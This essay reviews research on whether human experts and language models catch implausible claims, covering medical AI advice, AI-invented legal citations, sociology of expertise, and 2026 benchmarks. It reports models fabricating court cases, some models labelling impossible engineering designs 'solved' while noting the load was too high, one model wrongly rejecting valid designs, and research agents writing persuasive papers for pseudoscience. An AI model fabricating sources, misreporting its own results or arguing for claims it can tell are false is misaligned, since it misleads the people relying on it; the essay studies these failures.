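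*For the record*, a review of research on such software, notes that missing information is harder to notice because nothing on the page prompts the reader to look for it. It also reports that human review of notes produced by speech recognition, a different technology, cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Careful review can therefore work well when the reviewer has something reliable to compare the text with.

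A doctor who rejects too much advice may catch more errors but also loses correct answers. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the topic, people overrode an algorithm's advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and that this tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. An experiment on whether experts catch errors therefore needs to include correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

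### Experts compared with novices

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 members of the public photographs of skin and asked whether each one showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier suggested an answer for each photograph, and its suggestions were right for 10 of each person's 12 photographs. Some participants also saw a language model's explanation of the suggestion.

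Here is how the suggestions changed the public's accuracy, in percentage points:

| What participants saw | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Suggestion with a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations improved the overall result because the classifier was usually right, but they also made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong. If the two effects stayed the same size at other levels of accuracy, the explained suggestions would help on average whenever the classifier was right more than about 61% of the time. People can therefore score higher on average while becoming worse at noticing errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts even found vague or generic explanations more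 convincing.

The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. Wrong suggestions did not reduce the physicians' accuracy, even when they came with a persuasive explanation, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient.

That result is weaker than it sounds because, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have the same accuracy, despite having missed the classifier's error. The physicians' results also can't be compared directly with the public's, because the two groups did different tasks.

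The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the students deferred to incorrect advice noticeably more often than experienced doctors did. According to Xu, this is because an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a novice may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

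Other students seem to have had the same difficulty. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so feeling that they had learned something from it did not indicate whether it had helped.

Experience protects doctors less if they see the machine's answer before forming their own. In the dermatology experiments, when the machine's suggestion was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they saw it first. Doctors who have already made a diagnosis can notice that the machine's differs, but if they start from the machine's diagnosis they may only look for reasons to accept it. Asking for the doctor's own view first is an easy precaution, although it takes up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

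### Invented cases in court

Lawyers' mistakes with AI leave a public record, because judges write about them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 129 cases in May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

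Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so the total is not a count of failures by lawyers. But the record also includes professionals. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, according to an extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

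The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim filed in New York against an airline. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for their reply. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with invented quotations.

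That name isn't suspicious, because it looks like a passenger's claim against a real airline, which a lawyer would expect to find in such a brief. Experience with aviation cases might even make it more convincing. Exposing it required looking for the decision in a court record or a legal database.

The airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. Mata's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, so they were not independent evidence that the cases existed. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had not simply failed to spot a falsehood but had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the challenge.

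Lawyers who know that their brief contains errors may still not remove them all. According to Masnick, lawyers for a US campaign group who had cited fake cases filed a corrected brief in 2026 containing more fake cases. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained about invented quotations in a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. Searching for the cases by name would not catch these errors, because the cases are real.

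### Why the court record can't give a rate

The database leaves out every invented citation that a lawyer deleted before filing, and every one that neither the court nor the other side noticed. Two very different situations could therefore produce the same record:

| Invented citations (imaginary figures) | Careful lawyers | Careless lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by AI | 10,000 | 500 |
| Removed before filing | 9,800 | 0 |
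| Filed in court | 200 | 500 |
| Noticed by a court and recorded | 100 | 100 |
| Never noticed | 100 | 400 |

The careful lawyers caught 98% of the falsehoods and the careless ones caught none, but each group added 100 entries to the database. Nobody knows the figures in the other rows for real courts. The total also depends on how easily Charlotin can find decisions, and he says his coverage is best in the United States because court information is more accessible there.

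Even the trend is hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which is plausible because recent models rarely invent references. But the count would also fall if lawyers had become more careful or courts had stopped remarking on such errors.

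*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases, so its total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's, which mostly excludes mere allegations.

Undetected errors are better documented in science than in the courts in one respect. Yin checked references directly instead of waiting for someone to complain, so the audit could find errors that every previous reader had missed. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the non-existent references, which were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career authors. That would fit the finding that novices are worse at catching errors, but those authors may simply use AI more. Neither the audit nor the court database can count false references that authors removed before posting or filing their work.

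### Which errors a reader can notice

None of these studies sorted errors by how implausible they were, so they give only indirect evidence about which ones experts catch. An expert can often reject a claim that is wrong in kind or scale just by reading it, as with the raised weight that was supposed to run a lamp all night. But an ordinary detail that is wrong fits everything the expert knows about the subject, so reading alone is unlikely to expose it.

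| False claim | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A 10-kilogram weight raised two metres can run a lamp all night | A rough calculation |
| An adult should take 50 grams of paracetamol, not 500 milligrams | Knowledge of normal doses |
| A doctor applied a splint to this patient | The patient's record, or having been there |
| A paper appeared in 2019, not 2018 | The paper itself |
| "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" is a precedent | A search for the decision |
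| A real decision supports a point that it doesn't discuss | Reading the decision |

Experts can usually catch the first two errors by judging whether the claim is plausible, but they can rarely catch the other four this way unless they remember the fact. A lawyer may still doubt the last claim if the supposed ruling conflicts with settled law. If the ruling is what one would expect from a court, the lawyer has to read the decision to find the error.

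Rules for lawyers have begun to reflect this. One amendment to court rules requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The second check takes much longer than the first. If a brief cites 20 cases, and it takes two minutes to confirm that a case exists and 20 minutes to read it, confirming that they all exist takes 40 minutes and reading them takes nearly seven hours.

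Checking only the citations that look odd can miss invented ones, because an invented citation may look as ordinary as the rest. Checking a few at random isn't much safer. If two of 20 citations are invented, a lawyer who looks up five at random has only a 45% chance of finding at least one.

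## Arguments over whether expert judgement can be learned from language alone

A lawyer can look up a citation, but the physicists who ignored Clapham's paper on gravitational waves relied mostly on what they already knew. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, which have processed far more physics than any of those physicists could read, can make the same judgement. This is partly because they disagree about what an expert's judgement consists of.

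### Learning from a closed group

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that knowledge belongs to groups. Individuals acquire it through socialisation, by spending time among a group's members until its ways of speaking and acting become natural. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words.

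Collins compares a research group to a family. A child learns the names of things from a few adults who use the same names every time. A research group also consists of a few people who meet often, trust one another and control who joins, so they can build new ideas on shared assumptions. A language model instead starts with written language, which children learn mostly at school, and it takes in the opinions of every group on the internet at once.

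He doesn't think the problem is a lack of consciousness. He imagines a conscious newborn who can miraculously read and who learns about the world only from the internet. He argues that without guidance about what to read, the child would form no stable picture of the world.

Nobody can test that case, and the argument may rule out too much. Collins used it to explain false answers, such as ChatGPT's list of six of his books, which included one that didn't seem to exist and two with titles adapted from other authors' books. Recent models rarely invent references, even though they weren't raised in a family. Collins anticipated this objection, and argued that developers could fix book titles by adding a program that checks them against a list, but that the general tendency to give false answers would remain.

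Collins and Thorne apply the social argument to the fringe paper. They say that the physicists' reasons for ignoring it were almost entirely tacit, and that physicists acquire such reasons by talking within small groups. Language models have little access to speech and do not take part in these groups' discussions.

One of their examples shows how practical knowledge can be missing from print. In the early days of the TEA laser, a high-voltage gas laser, many scientists worked from circuit diagrams and built lasers that failed. They put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where it needed a long lead to reach the top electrode. A group with a working laser kept the lead short by mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. The length mattered because a longer lead has higher inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current more strongly. Newcomers could copy the arrangement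 without knowing this, and the explanation became widely available only later.

This example supports only the claim that the information was once missing from the written record. People could write it down and eventually did. Collins and Thorne accept this, but add that an active field of science keeps producing new knowledge of the same kind.

They also concede that a model might "stumble on" the physicists' criteria from written sources alone, because mainstream physics papers say little about detectors without a vacuum and rarely mention fringe journals. But they think physicists would be uncomfortable with statistics as a substitute for a sense of what is relevant, because statistical criteria would rule out all innovation from the start.

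Some evidence supports that worry. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose scientific hypotheses in two fields, and the proposals converged on similar ideas. The researchers also cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out and later won a Nobel Prize for it. They argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded his observation.

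But many human experts were hostile to Shechtman's result for years, so the example doesn't show that experts handle innovation better. A model also need not reject an idea because it is rare in the training text. It could learn to distinguish a new idea that nobody has tested from an old one that physicists have refuted, since people write about both. And models have produced impressive new results in mathematics. A commentary on Collins's work, *faking versus making* (2026), compares these results to Royen's proof because they connect existing ideas from separate parts of the literature. Its author expects less of models in fields where authorities disagree and accepted results can later turn out to be false.

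### What connects words to the world

A different objection from cognitive science would apply even if a model could read every expert's private conversations. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese symbols, so the learner never learns what any of them mean. Harnad concludes that some words must be connected to something outside language, such as the ability to recognise a horse by sight.

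His argument doesn't require every word to be grounded directly. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise a zebra at first sight. Language can therefore teach a great deal once a basic vocabulary is grounded, but the argument is a problem for a system with no grounding at all.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks,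 it doesn't know what would help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

A modern chatbot would give sensible advice about the bear, which weakens Bender and Koller's octopus example. They could reply that the chatbot was trained on many descriptions of bears and weapons, whereas the octopus had overheard only everyday chat. But that reply suggests that enough text can stand in for experience in many practical situations.

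How much grounding matters also depends on the kind of judgement. A model can calculate that a 10-kilogram weight raised two metres can't run a lamp all night without ever having lifted anything. Perception seems more important when a welder doubts a joint because of how it looks, or a chemist finds a measured curve suspiciously smooth.

Neuroscience adds evidence that language and reasoning are separable in people. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review two kinds of study. In the first, researchers scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then compare the brain activity to locate each person's language areas. Those areas respond strongly to sentences but very little when the same person does arithmetic or a working-memory test.

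The second kind of study involves people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In *Agrammatic but Numerate*, Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three people with severe aphasia who had great difficulty using word order to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. They could still solve subtraction problems in which the order of the numbers mattered.

These studies are good evidence that fluent language and sound reasoning don't always occur together, so a model's fluency is poor evidence of its judgement. But they don't rule out learning judgement from language. People often learn the rules of chess from a verbal explanation, whichever brain areas they later use to play. A language model also doesn't have to divide its work as a brain does. Training it to predict text could produce internal processes for arithmetic or logic, because these help it predict what comes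 next.

### What language can teach

Piantadosi has also argued, with Felix Hill in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), that language models probably have some grasp of meaning. They propose that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Physicists, for example, understand the term "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists, because they know how it relates to energy, friction and work. Those relations also explain why they reject plans for one. On this view, deciding whether a model has concepts requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and knowing that its training data was text is not enough.

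Studies of people born blind can test how much language teaches about something a person has never perceived. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar predictions about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them.

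An earlier experiment by members of the same group suggests that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than simply memorising descriptions. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), blind and sighted adults agreed substantially about animals' size, shape and texture but not their colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words.

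Language therefore conveyed a general understanding of colour better than it conveyed isolated facts. This is encouraging for machine judgement, because a plausibility heuristic also depends on how things usually fit together. Models' errors follow a similar pattern, since an arbitrary fact such as a birthday is hard to learn from text that mentions it once. But the comparison is limited, because blind people can touch a banana and have spent their lives talking to sighted people who answer their questions. The experiments show that people can gain this understanding without sight, but they do not show that a learner could gain it without any senses.

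Collins himself has made one of the strongest claims for learning expertise through language. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with the field's members for a long time, and they don't have to practise in the field themselves. Managers of large scientific projects need this expertise, as do reviewers who judge kinds of experiments they have never carried out.

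In its strongest form, Collins's hypothesis is that no conversation could distinguish someone with complete interactional expertise from someone who does the work. It implies that a person who had always been blind and used a wheelchair could, in principle, come to understand tennis as well as tennis players do by talking with them. Collins acknowledges that somebody has to play tennis, or there would be no tennis talk to learn from. He also allows that some limitations from birth might affect how the brain develops, so the claim may hold only for people who lose an ability later.

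To test the idea, Collins and his colleagues used the imitation game, in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which one is pretending. Blind people passed as sighted in 86% of cases, while sighted people passed as blind in 13%. This fits the hypothesis, because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people talk about being blind. Collins also told Scientific American, in *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong*, that colour-blind people could not be distinguished from people with normal colour vision.

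The social argument and the grounding argument support each other less than they may seem to. Collins objects that a language model learns from the wrong language, because it is trained on published text and misses the experts' conversations. He doesn't object that it has no eyes or hands.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test, reported in 2006, in which Collins played the imitation game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, none of them mathematical, for Collins and another physicist. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

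He took a harder test in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. Nine people answered eight new questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each of the 72 answers between one and four points without knowing who had written it. The average totals, out of 32, were:

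| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two ordinary social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists again rated Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues. The astronomers had much more training in physics than the social scientists but did little better, and the best of them had attended seminars and reviewed papers on the subject. The ordinary social scientists could hardly tell the groups apart. This is striking evidence for the value of conversation, but it comes from one unusually committed sociologist and a few comparisons.

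The test also showed how such knowledge goes out of date. Collins gave the physicists low marks for their answer on why a future detector should be underground, because he thought the main reason was to avoid the changing gravitational pull of the air as wind and weather altered its density. That had been the standard view ten years earlier, but specialists had since become more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground. A language model has a similar weakness because its training data ends at some date, although a search for recent papers would have corrected Collins's error.

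Collins also no longer knew many of the scientists in the field, and he found this loss harder to repair. In the first two days after the detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from 45 scientists. He knew only about 20 of them, whereas a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could understand the technical content, or ask someone to explain it, but he often couldn't tell how seriously to take a remark because he didn't know the person who had made it. He calls the missing skill domain-specific discrimination and says it takes years to acquire.

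Even at his best, Collins lacked some of the physicists' judgement. Four years after his first success in the imitation game, he could clearly use only one of their eight reasons for ignoring Clapham's paper. Collins and Thorne now say he lacked an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. Passing as an expert in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a person, or a chatbot, knows which papers to ignore.

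### What each of the eight reasons requires

The eight reasons don't all depend on the same kind of knowledge. Some could come from the paper's own text, some from records of authors and journals, and some from conversation or from practice as a physicist. This table gives the least demanding source that seems likely to be enough in most cases:

| Reason for ignoring the paper | Main requirement | What might still be missing |
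|---|---|---|
| Training directs attention to other publications | Practice | Why physicists choose those publications |
| Subtle aspects of style | Text | Whether a strange style hides a good idea |
| Unknown journal | Records | Whether the journal is new or disreputable |
| Unknown author | Records | Whether the author is a capable newcomer |
| No earlier contact with this or similar papers | Records | Whether others rejected the work or never saw it |
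| Little scientific accomplishment | Records | How good the author's earlier work was |
| A small circle of authors citing each other | Records | Whether the field is simply small |
| An attack on relativity past its "sell-by date" | Conversation | Little, for a dispute this well known |

Six of the eight reasons mainly require text or records. Collins would object that this misses the tacit knowledge of what a physicist ought to have heard of. But for journals, citation records could largely supply this knowledge. If thousands of papers on gravitational waves cite certain journals and almost none cite *Progress in Physics*, where Clapham's paper appeared, a program can detect the difference from those records alone.

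The last reason could arguably also go under text, since many books explain why physicists accept relativity. It is under conversation because Collins learned it that way, and because less famous disputes may end without anyone saying so in print.

Style is the most surprising entry. Software can detect some of it, even though it sounds like knowledge that nobody can write down. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes the filters at arXiv, a website where physicists post papers before peer review. One filter compares a paper's technical words with those of each research field. Its designer, Paul Ginsparg, built it to sort papers by subject and was surprised that the ones it couldn't place were often fringe work. A second filter ignores technical words and counts only the most common words in the language. It also picks out papers by outsiders, who haven't learned the usual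 style.

So physicists' knowledge of style can be tacit and still leave clear traces in their text. People who make the social argument often conclude that because the knowledge is tacit, text lacks the information, which doesn't follow. Style may become less useful, though, as more outsiders write with language models.

### Testing both sides on papers that experts ignored

Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, report that arXiv's filters would have flagged Clapham's paper. Over one year, human moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filters had flagged 88% of the rejected papers they could process. This supports the view that expert judgement can be learned from language alone, at least for judging papers by obvious outsiders.

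The 88% figure calls for some caution because the filters' results and the moderators' decisions are not independent. Moderators see some of the results before they decide, and their decisions help to train the filters. The figure also leaves out acceptable papers that the filters flagged, so it doesn't measure how much good work the filters would reject if nobody checked. Reyes-Galindo describes a paper with unusual mathematics that ended up in the low-status "general physics" category. A scientist who knew the methods didn't think its author was a crank, but said that one of its diagrams would make physicists suspicious.

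Collins and colleagues then tried four papers that looked respectable but that they believed insiders didn't take seriously. The filters didn't flag any of the four as fringe work:

- Joseph Weber's 1996 paper claimed a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s and found nobody who had read it.
- A 1989 paper reported signals from two gravitational-wave detectors at about the time of a supernova, an exploding star.
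- A 2015 paper returned to a dispute about the Casimir effect, a force between surfaces that are very close together. One expert called such papers technically correct but said they added nothing new.
- A 1978 paper discussed the pressure of sound waves. A referee privately warned Reyes-Galindo and his co-authors that citing it might revive a silly argument.

Weber's paper fits the social argument best. He had founded the field, so hardly any reasons for dismissing a paper based on style or records would apply to him. Physicists ignored the paper because they had stopped believing his earlier claims. By August 2015 it had eight citations, three by Collins himself and one by Weber's wife. These citation records gave little help, because a paper can also have few citations because it is dull, and the 1978 paper had 93.

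The supernova paper is better evidence for the other side. According to the paper, signals of that size would require about 2,400 solar masses to turn entirely into gravitational waves. The star that exploded had only about 20 solar masses. A reader could therefore see from the text that something was badly wrong, either with the signals or with the accepted theory of the detectors. The filters at arXiv missed it because they compare patterns of words and don't check whether the numbers make sense.

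Collins and colleagues chose papers that they expected the filters to miss, so the failure on all four doesn't show how often the filters fail in general. Two of the cases are debatable, since only one referee warned about the 1978 paper and some physicists still respected the work on the Casimir effect. The test also used word-counting software from about 2015. A language model that can follow an argument might do better on some of these papers, but on Weber's it would still need to know what physicists thought of him.

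### Three different claims about language models

Writers who doubt that models can acquire expert judgement often combine three claims: that text lacks the necessary information, that training fails to extract it, and that only a participant in the field can make the judgement. Each claim could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

If the information is missing, no improvement in the model will help. Suppose that 100 papers look equally respectable and have few citations. Physicists have dismissed 10 of them as discredited and are simply not interested in the other 90. If nothing in print separates the two groups, the most accurate guess is that every paper is merely uninteresting. That guess is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 discredited papers. In general, if T is the available text and J is the insiders' verdict, the highest accuracy that anyone can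 reach from text is

Σ_T P(T) · max_J P(J | T)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. In other words, for each text the judge picks the verdict that most often goes with it. A better model can get closer to this ceiling but can't exceed it. Only more information can raise the ceiling.

If a judge, human or machine, could pick out discredited papers with access only to published text, that would be evidence against the first claim. The test would need papers whose reputation nobody had yet described in print. Weber's 1996 paper no longer qualifies, because Collins has written about it several times and a model could have learned the physicists' verdict from him. The success of arXiv's filters already counts against the claim for most of the eight reasons, but the claim is much more plausible for knowledge that hasn't left a research group, such as the position of the laser's capacitor.

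A model may also fall short of the ceiling. If a person with the same documents outperforms it, the documents contain the information and the model isn't using it. The supernova paper shows this kind of failure in a simple filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in a similar way when it chose the wrong scientist even though it could state the facts that ruled that person out. If a new prompt or further training on the same text fixes the problem, that supports the second claim over the first. The second claim would lose support if models matched the best human readers who had only the same text. It could also hold for one generation of models but not the next.

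The third claim has two versions. The first is that people can acquire the judgement only by participating, perhaps because they learn it by making mistakes in front of colleagues. An outsider who matched insiders on new cases, year after year, would count against this. Collins passed as a physicist without ever doing physics, which is partial evidence against it, although he did take part in physicists' conversations for decades.

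In the other version, a verdict from someone with no standing in the field isn't an expert judgement, however accurate it is. This is a claim about what the word "judgement" means or about who should have authority, so no test of accuracy could count against it. It may be a good reason for a journal to keep human editors, but it gives no reason to expect a model to make more mistakes. A reader who wants to know whether a paper is worth reading can ignore this version.

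### Images, speech, tools and feedback

Many current models learn from more than text, so an argument about text alone may no longer apply to them. A model trained on captioned photographs has some connection between the word "zebra" and what zebras look like, which is the kind Harnad asked for. Training on images should help a model judge claims about a weld or a skin lesion. It would not help with Weber's paper, because no photograph shows that his colleagues had stopped believing him.

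Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining a community such as the gravitational-wave physicists and picking up their understanding from conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins did. They also consider it dangerous to train models on speech from everywhere, because science depends on control over who joins the discussion. Models can already process speech, so the main obstacle to learning from the right conversations would be getting the physicists' permission to listen.

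Private writing might supply part of the same knowledge. The referee's warning about the 1978 paper was in writing, and so were the emails that Collins struggled to interpret in 2015. A model given a group's full archive might learn whose objections others usually take up and whose they ignore. Collins argues that the meaning of an email depends on earlier social contact between the people involved, so he would probably expect this to work poorly, but an experiment could settle the question.

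Tools mainly help with the five reasons that depend on records. A model with a search tool can look up a journal, an author's earlier papers and the pattern of citations instead of relying on what it remembers from training. It can also calculate quantities such as the mass needed to explain the supernova signals. But it still has to decide which facts to look up and what they mean.

Feedback could have the largest effect, depending on where it comes from. Bisht and colleagues note that published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratories. They cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on previously unpublished failures to make certain crystals. The experiments it selected had better results than those chosen by experienced chemists. The model learned from recorded results, not from conversation among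 chemists, so the study is good evidence that the right data can sometimes produce judgement that seems to come from long practice.

Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences makes a model's answers less varied, and argue that it pushes those answers towards the raters' consensus. This may help a model to reject familiar errors but make it less likely to consider a strange idea that is correct. Results from experiments or computer-checked proofs don't depend on raters' opinions, and the theorem on labelled falsehoods requires only that the labels be correct, whatever their source. However, such results are slow and expensive to obtain in much of science. A proof checker can respond within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material may take months and still give an ambiguous result.

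An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model different kinds of information and having it judge new papers before anyone has published an opinion of them. One version would have only the papers, another would add records of authors and journals, and a third would add a research group's emails and recorded meetings. If the second version's judgements matched those of the group's members as well as the third's did, the group's conversations added little for those papers. If only the third did well, the published record probably lacked something the group knew. If all three failed, the model might be using the information badly, or the judgement might depend on something the group never puts into words.

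## Tests of language models as judges of implausible claims

Several studies from 2026 tested language models on claims or designs that an expert would reject. Some models recognised an impossibility when asked about it directly, but accepted it when it was part of a larger task. In the same year, models solved famous problems in mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof.

### Designs that would collapse or burst

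In October 2026, Yang and Wang used their beam and disk problems to test whether models that can calculate a physical limit also reject a design that breaks it. They tested 12 models, and used two independent numerical methods to calculate the limits almost exactly. If the limit is c and the problem states a load or speed d, the margin is

m = d/c − 1

A positive margin means the stated load exceeds the collapse load, which makes the design impossible. In one problem, the stated load factor was 2.211, 30% above the 1.701 at which the beam would collapse.

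Each beam problem asked for four quantities. Three don't depend on the stated load, so they have correct values even if the load is too great. The fourth is the bending moment that remains at the middle support after loading and unloading, which has no correct value if the beam has collapsed. The model had to label its whole reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Separate questions asked only for the limit. Here are the results for seven of the models:

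| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid designs rejected (of 38) | Limits calculated precisely enough (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
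| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

Poor calculation can't explain the low scores at the bottom of the table. Every model's median error in calculating the limit was 0.014% or less, yet the last three models accepted beams 10% to 30% beyond collapse. GPT-6-Luna's high score on beams is misleading because it also rejected many valid designs.

The last three models accepted 74 impossible designs in all. Of those replies, 27 contradicted themselves by reporting "solved" even though they described the load or speed as too high or gave a limit below it. All 27 came from the two Opus models. Another 29 replies gave answers that fitted a different design, such as a beam with a stronger section at its middle support.

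The original wording left some room for that reading because it didn't specify which section determines the strength at the support, so Yang and Wang ran the beam problems again with the rule spelled out. Opus 5 then rejected 5 of the 20 impossible beams, up from none. In 13 of the 15 replies that accepted an impossible beam, it still stated that the load was too great. Ambiguity was therefore only a small part of the problem.

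On a new set of beams, Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 designs when the problem asked only for the invalid quantity, and 18 of 20 when it also asked for three valid ones. If the model accepted impossible loads to keep the three valid answers, it should have rejected more designs when the problem asked only for the invalid quantity.

Asking only whether a design was feasible worked much better than asking for a full answer. Of 40 new impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 in full answers but none when feasibility was the only question. It could judge feasibility correctly but often didn't apply that judgement in its full answers.

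The study has no human comparison. Engineers might do better, but people also overlook false premises, as the trick question about Moses shows.

### Research agents given absurd claims

*PseudoBench* (2026) tests research agents, which are models that plan a study, run code and write up the results as a paper. It gives them 200 claims that are untestable or contradict well-established science, each with supposed evidence. One task is to invent a perpetual motion machine. Six of the seven agents ran on GPT-5.4 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7.

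The agents refused outright between 0% and 4% of the time, and took 4 to 14 minutes on average to produce a paper. The benchmark's main result is a measure called "resistance", and the highest for any agent was 27.4%. A model acting as judge scores each paper from 0 to 100 on quality, loyalty to the claim and persuasiveness, and resistance is 100 minus the average of the three scores. It is therefore not a refusal rate, and a well-written paper that refuted the claim might score 100, 0 and 0, for a resistance of only 67.

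A more useful measure is the share of papers that abandoned or substantially corrected the claim, which ranged from 1.5% to 13.4%. Even that partly reflects the instructions, which told the agents to support the claim. The researchers also gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a neutral version of the instructions:

| Codex's papers | Told to support the claim | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90.0 | 89.1 |
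| Loyalty to the claim | 77.6 | 42.5 |
| Persuasiveness | 74.2 | 19.7 |
| Papers that abandoned or substantially corrected the claim | 7.0% | 48.5% |

Much of the original result therefore came from models following instructions rather than failing to recognise nonsense. *PseudoBench* counts the remaining 51.5% of papers as support for pseudoscience. That figure may be too high, because it includes every paper that scored above the minimum for preserving the claim, even if the paper weakened the claim considerably.

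How the researchers chose the claims also suggests that models can recognise them as absurd. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 1,271 candidates for absurdity and sampled from the highest-rated ones, which human annotators then reviewed. As with the beams, models seem to judge better when asked about plausibility, although Sonnet 4.6 was not one of the models that wrote the papers.

The agents stuck to claims about physics, engineering and earth science more than to claims about mathematics or mysticism. The researchers suggest that an agent can check mathematics by calculation, while mystical claims don't resemble science. A false claim about an engine uses familiar formulas, but the agent has no quick way to test it.

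A human annotator scored 100 of the papers and agreed closely with the model that acted as judge. However, no human researchers received the same assignments, so the study can't show how many people would have refused them.

### Chatbots supplied with fringe papers

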